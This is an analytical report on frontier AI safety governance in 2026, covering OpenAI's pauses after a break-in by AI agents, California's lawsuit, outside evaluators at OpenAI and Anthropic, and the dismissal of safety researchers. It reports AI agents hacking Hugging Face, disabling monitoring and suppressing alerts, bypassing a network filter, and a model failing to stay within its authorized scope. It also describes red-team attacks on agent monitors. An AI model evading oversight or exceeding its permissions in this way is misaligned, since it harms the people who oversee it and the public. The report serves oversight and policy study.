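After discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet, then restarted them one by one under tighter controls. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

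The Preparedness Framework called for a full halt at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let some work on Astra continue. This arguably complied with the rule, because the company had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. It reached that conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, where it also judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. The halt rule therefore never stopped the whole project. Gathering the evidence may really have taken three weeks, but leaders who decide when to declare a threshold crossed can delay the declaration until the safeguards are ready.

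The new alarm procedure is probably the most useful reform. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new procedure, uncertainty is a reason to stop, and an engineer who pauses a run is following instructions even if the pause delays the work.

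But the procedure depends on working alarms. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-using work with its most capable models. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the previous version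 as its most aligned model to date.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Before or after the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 27 | Let the test continue | A security alert | Before the break-in, but nobody stopped the test |
| July 5 | Took the shared service offline, then resumed testing | An outage | After agents took over the service, before the break-in |
| July 19 to 20 | Began stopping the test runs | A security alert | After the break-in |
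| August | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | The break-in and Astra's test results | After the break-in, before Astra's release |
| September | Paused tool-using work with its most capable models | An agent that evaded a network filter | After the evasion |
| September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | Before release |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety work can stop a release in time. The company gave up a planned release because tests found a problem. However, its leaders already had other reasons for caution. The Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed the company, other states had told it to preserve documents, and another escape would have been very embarrassing. The decision shows that leaders sometimes listen to their testers, but not that the testers could have blocked a launch the leaders wanted.

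It is also unclear who decided on the August pauses. OpenAI's posts attribute each decision to "we" and name neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board committee. The Next Web noted at the time that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. Under the framework, it would have been Altman or his delegate. Kolter's committee may have insisted on a delay, or it may have learned of the pauses afterward. The first would suggest that it has much more power than the second would. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the committee's decisions, as the energy secretary must publish his replies to the nuclear weapons safety board.

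OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. The company listed nine safety publications between October 7 and November 9, and none was a new framework. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a later proposal by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman did not define the first threshold.

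### The California lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and kept testing despite evidence that those safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on these allegations.

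Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that this is the company's own count, not a list of 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

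OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. But this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

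The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert on July 19 started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. If the case goes to trial, internal messages could resolve this and show who saw the warnings in May and June.

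Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Altman or his delegate can currently rewrite the Preparedness Framework unless the board objects. The court order matters most for the company's internal checks because neither Altman nor the board could relax a judge's requirements for how OpenAI tests its models. One of the defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee is supposed to oversee that testing.

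## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside groups would assess its models from inside the company. A month earlier, Anthropic had given laptops and office space to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Before these arrangements, the people who judged the companies' safety were either employees or outsiders who saw mostly what the companies chose to show them.

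### Anthropic's safety officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of responsible scaling officer to make sure the company follows the policy. Under the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, staff wrote a report on a new model's dangers and colleagues commented on it. The officer and the chief executive then decided together whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and whose members own no shares in the company.

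Formally, this gave the officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, was also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he knew the models well and was also judging work he had helped to lead.

The policy also contained a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped it in a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a sole developer could not make it. The policy let the chief executive and the officer propose changes and the board approve them after consulting the Trust, so the people bound by the pledge could remove it without asking anyone outside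 the company's governing bodies.

Anthropic has changed smaller rules too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons once applied to any AI that could give threat actors significant help. Under the new wording, a model crosses it only if it can "functionally substitute" for experts who are hard to find. Anthropic's risk report says its models may give threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. There may be good technical reasons for the new wording, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

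The Trust can now demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. The Next Web says it has not asked for one.

### What outsiders could do before they moved in

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first, a 2025 pilot, covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed it. METR found that Anthropic was justified, on balance, in removing the passages it cut from the public version, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

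In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR (2026) reviewed that version, expected Anthropic to revise it, and reviewed the new version in March. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a safety report even if it can't block the model.

But a report can leave things out. That spring, METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of models automating AI research. The argument relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of the report.

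METR also tested the companies' systems by attacking them. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where it worked with an employee of Redwood Research and again found new vulnerabilities. These findings are probably the best evidence for bringing in outsiders, since both companies employ capable people to build these monitors. But insiders might have found the same vulnerabilities if they had also been given three weeks to look.

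Such access was unusual. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Even with good access to a model, outside evaluators learn little about how the company uses it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) argues that many risks depend on a developer's internal systems and practices. It recommends that outsiders examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls it places on them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. It also recommends that this work be continuous, with detailed public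 reports at least every quarter.

### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both promised in September to embed outside evaluators, but settling the terms was harder. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters report, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open.

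Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees access to its internal systems. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

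METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and share reasoned conclusions about it. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

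METR looks fairly independent financially. It says it accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could probably survive financially without Anthropic's goodwill. But it needs Anthropic's permission to do the work, and a threat to withdraw that permission might influence an evaluator as much as a threat to withhold a fee.

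Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only group in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier receive less information, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights after the review.

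Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, since a resident examiner hears things that a visitor would miss. But METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or send the examiners home, and the examiners have a government agency behind them that can restrict the bank's business.

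### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each of its four groups a different subject. The blogger thezvi details the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoting OpenAI and Apollo Research.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether a model could covertly work against its developers, by testing four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
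- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring such behavior out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- Safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

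Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to check the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' alignment after training. A follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027 and would also examine how the results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside a model. It will monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behavior. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. This work is useful, but closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

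| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which often approves individual team members too |
| Who pays? | METR's funders | METR's funders for METR; OpenAI has paid other assessors in the past |
| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exceptions | Selected models, data and records on an agreed subject |
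| Which staff may they speak to? | Staff in general, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Mainly people OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| What may they decide? | What to conclude | What to conclude, within the agreed scope |
| What may they publish? | Their findings, with narrow redactions they can dispute | Findings after redactions, on terms that differ by group |
| What if leaders reject a finding? | METR can publish it, but the work goes on | The groups can publish what their terms allow, but the work goes on |

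According to a 2025 summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensated assessors with money or subsidized computing power, and the compensation did not depend on favorable results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor who wants another contract may still be reluctant to criticize the company.

The publication rules are most detailed for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

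Under an unusual rule, Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, a gap in the logs would count as proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumors, and a refusal would look bad. But an engineer who knows that management will be asked to confirm her remark may decide not to make it.

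### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

The critics mainly complain that this is not the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also says that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees at all. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

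Access to Slack is important because it lets assessors find information that may not have reached a company's leaders. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the leaders handling the July outage had not heard about the agents' message board. An assessor who could read employees' chats might have told them, but would have needed luck to learn of it from a list of approved contacts alone.

The scope is also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the terms it cites come from the parties' own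 announcements.

Thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the main job of the internal auditors that Schuett recommends. None of them focuses mainly on the security controls on OpenAI's agents either, although GovAI had listed these among its three priorities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a weakness in such controls.

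Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators after the attack, so he knew what access they had needed, but he also had a dispute with the company.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

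The reply is partly fair. A few months earlier, OpenAI had given the investigators of the Hugging Face attack just six days on site, so four months is real progress. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes cooling-off periods and protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. But OpenAI could have measured its terms against the broader ones Anthropic had announced a month before, or against the recommendations GovAI had published in September, even though nobody had made either a standard.

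Delays in publishing findings could also become a problem. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but a delay mostly helps managers if the finding is that they ignored a warning.

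### From an invitation to a legal duty

The AI Assurance Levels, a scale proposed in January 2026, are one way to compare these arrangements. They run from AAL-1, audits of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to work even if people try to deceive the auditor. The lower levels require the auditor to assume that people are telling the truth.

Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks seem to belong near the bottom of that scale. METR's position at Anthropic may rank somewhat higher if it lasts, since METR's staff can look at systems directly. It is still far from the top, because if Anthropic ran an undisclosed project on separate servers, METR's staff would not necessarily see it from their laptops.

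All of these audits are also voluntary, apart from whatever political force the White House Accord has. In the states, Illinois's SB 315 deals with requiring outside audits, and California's AB 1405 deals with licensing auditors. A legal requirement would keep a company from ending an audit that had become uncomfortable. Licensing could make a developer less likely to hire an auditor who doesn't understand the technology or badly needs the contract. Someone with authority over the developer would still have to act on what the auditor found.

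### Whether to have both

Insiders are much better placed to recognize odd test results and to respond at any hour when something goes wrong. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alarms would be useless if staff had to wait for an outside committee. The advantage of outsiders is that a chief executive can't cut their pay, reassign them or make their shares worth less. The chief executive can refuse to renew their access, but they can tell the public about the refusal.

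OpenAI's warnings of May and June 2026 help test whether a project needs both. If METR's staff had been inside OpenAI that May, on the terms Anthropic gave METR in October, they might have heard about the agents' message board from the employees who saw it, and warned the research leaders. METR's staff might also have missed it. The outsiders who investigated the attack in August had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

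Even if METR had noticed, it could not have stopped the test. An internal engineer with the authority to pause the test could have stopped it, but the on-call staff saw no need. Combining outside evaluators with internal staff would have worked only if what the evaluators knew had reached someone with that authority.

Neither company's arrangement clearly provides that route, and GovAI is right to ask for explicit ways to escalate a concern. At OpenAI, an assessor could send an urgent finding to management and the board's Safety and Security Committee on the same day, since the committee can halt a release. At Anthropic, METR could send it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already demand an audit. The Trust would also need the power to delay a training run until it had an answer, because otherwise it couldn't act on the warning.

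Having both kinds of reviewer also creates risks. Employees may relax because they assume METR will catch a problem, as Boeing's reviewers may have relied on one another. Outsiders who share an office with researchers for a year may come to think like them. Each added organization also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had exceeded their intended boundaries during cyber tests run by two outside partners.

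These risks seem worth accepting for a project that could do catastrophic harm, as long as the outsiders keep sensitive material on the developer's premises. The stronger objection to relying on embedded evaluators is that they work best when there are several developers, as there are now. METR tested the monitoring at both companies within a year, and critics could see how limited OpenAI's terms were because Anthropic had just offered better ones. A sole developer would face no such comparison, so it could offer its evaluators six weeks and a list of approved contacts, and they would have to accept or learn nothing about the only frontier models. For such a project, a law would have to set the evaluators' minimum access before they arrived and let someone other than the developer choose them.

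## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and the law on AI whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees telling them things that are not in any report. On October 1, 2026, six weeks before OpenAI announced its own evaluators, the company dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for METR. The three say OpenAI punished them for their safety work or for talking to outsiders, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if the researchers' account is right, the law may not help them much.

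### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The news site Vox exposed the agreements that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. OpenAI then dropped the threat. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered little protection.

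In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

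1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned pay because of such criticism.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
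4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Both were internal, but the letter's second principle also called for a way to raise concerns with regulators and outside experts. By 2026, METR was doing much of what the letter had wanted an independent organization to do.

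### How the dismissals came about

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that OpenAI's monitoring software checks for misconduct. OpenAI also used this reasoning to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to keep this reasoning readable. Wang and leaders from several AI companies were co-authors.

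In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

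Korbak also knew Greenblatt, because METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help investigate the attack. The two communicated through OpenAI's own chat system and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. Wang had signed a July letter in which more than a thousand AI company employees called for slower development.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, suspecting that they had told Greenblatt about the company's model designs. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings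 at the same hour and dismissed them.

Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information. METR has since hired him.

### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that the inquiry took place, that some of the researchers communicated with Greenblatt on Signal, and that all three had openly raised safety concerns. They disagree about nearly everything that would show whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly.

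| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For their safety advocacy or their work with outside groups | For violating clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Did they leak secrets? | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information; the company has not published details |
| Did contact with METR matter? | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was the reason | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
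| Was Signal the problem? | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice | It was not an approved channel, but was not the only reason |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one message by mistake and reported it | The company had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. He also writes in his post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that "talking to METR was my job." OpenAI said in a statement on October 9 that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the violations were repeated, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

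Wang's case is particularly unclear. She says OpenAI cited her repeated access to the executive's email, but a spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. OpenAI might have objected to something she did with the information, though she says she did not share it with anyone.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's side. Korbak had written, in a post that thezvi quotes, that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had tolerated his open criticism, and the dismissals came only after the leak inquiry. It may also have found evidence that it can't publish without revealing more about its models or employees. But this doesn't explain why it gave the researchers no written reasons, since it could have sent each of them a private letter about information they had already seen.

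The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. They may have been an ordinary precaution against hackers, but the researchers can no longer show OpenAI the full record if it doubts that the conversations were innocent.

Similar disputes have become public before. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, Silicon UK reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only given three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

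In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company learns from this. Several disputed cases make employees less likely to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, though they don't prove that the latest dismissal was retaliation.

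### What has happened since

On October 8, the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, though thezvi points out that it would probably have said so whether or not it meant it.

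On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them, and set a deadline of November 13.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI admitted METR in November. No lawsuit by any of the three appears to have become public by early December. The California Attorney General doesn't mention the dismissals in the introduction to his complaint against OpenAI.

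The effect on other employees is harder to judge, because Korbak and Wang both have a dispute with the company and nobody has published a survey of its staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him that they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Their worry is plausible because OpenAI has not said exactly which rule the three broke. Employees who knew the rule could follow it and keep talking to METR, but without that explanation, a cautious employee may avoid outsiders altogether.

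### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It is the main American law written for employees who report dangers from frontier AI, but its protection has several conditions.

The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A researcher who tests models for this would qualify, but a product engineer who happened to see the same behavior might not. An independent contractor would not qualify.

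The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control.

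She can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not retaliate against her for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. An OpenAI exit agreement that barred such a report would therefore be unlawful today.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

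The quarterly rule could make a difference. The House Democrats, citing The New York Times, say two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the employees had used the anonymous channel and their warning had met the law's conditions, it would also have gone to the directors. However, a quarter is longer than the eight weeks between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery of the attack. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to act on a warning, though it protects the person who gives it.

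### EU rules and the bill in Congress

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2, 2026. It is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants, whatever their duties, and lets them go straight to a public authority. They may also publish what they know if the authority doesn't take appropriate action, usually within three months, or if the public faces imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone who made a protected report must prove that it had another reason.

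The directive covers a report only if it concerns a breach of the law, the limitation that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could itself be a breach. It is less clear whether the directive would help a researcher employed and dismissed by an American company in San Francisco.

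US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let others steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but that it was still pending on November 5.

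*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses two days before that date. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A researcher deciding whom to tell about a danger would face these rules:

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, as introduced | "Right to Warn" principles |
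| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A manager or internal investigator | Protected | Protected | Would be protected | Protected |
| A government authority | Protected, if it is federal or the state attorney general | Protected, if it is a designated authority | Would be protected | Protected |
| A private evaluator | Not protected | Not a designated channel | Not on the list | Protected, if she keeps trade secrets out |
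| The press or public | Not protected | Protected as a last resort or in an emergency | Not on the list | Protected, with limits on confidential information |

The legal entries assume that her report also meets the other conditions. The last column describes the signatories' requests, which have no legal force.

### Would SB 53 protect the three researchers?

Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, since both studied how to monitor dangerous models and worked on the investigation of the attack. Wang also worked in safety, but whether she is covered depends on her exact duties. Their concerns are less certain to qualify. A warning that a new design would make models harder to monitor could describe a "specific and substantial danger" if it concerned a particular model and risk, but a general objection to opaque designs probably would not.

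Anything they told Greenblatt or METR would be hard to protect under whistleblower law, because neither Redwood Research nor METR is a government authority or part of OpenAI. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, reached the same conclusion about California law. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and that such disclosure "probably shouldn't be" protected. He took no position on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

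OpenAI had asked Korbak to work with METR, so talking to them was part of his job, and he may not have thought of it as whistleblowing. But an employer's permission does not by itself give an employee legal protection. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a contract or a specific law says otherwise.

The researchers' best legal argument would rest on what they said inside the company. Balesni says he raised his concerns with a board member and an executive, and Korbak says he objected internally to METR's limited access. If any of these conversations met SB 53's conditions, OpenAI could not lawfully punish the researcher for it. The researcher would have to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate,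 independent reasons.

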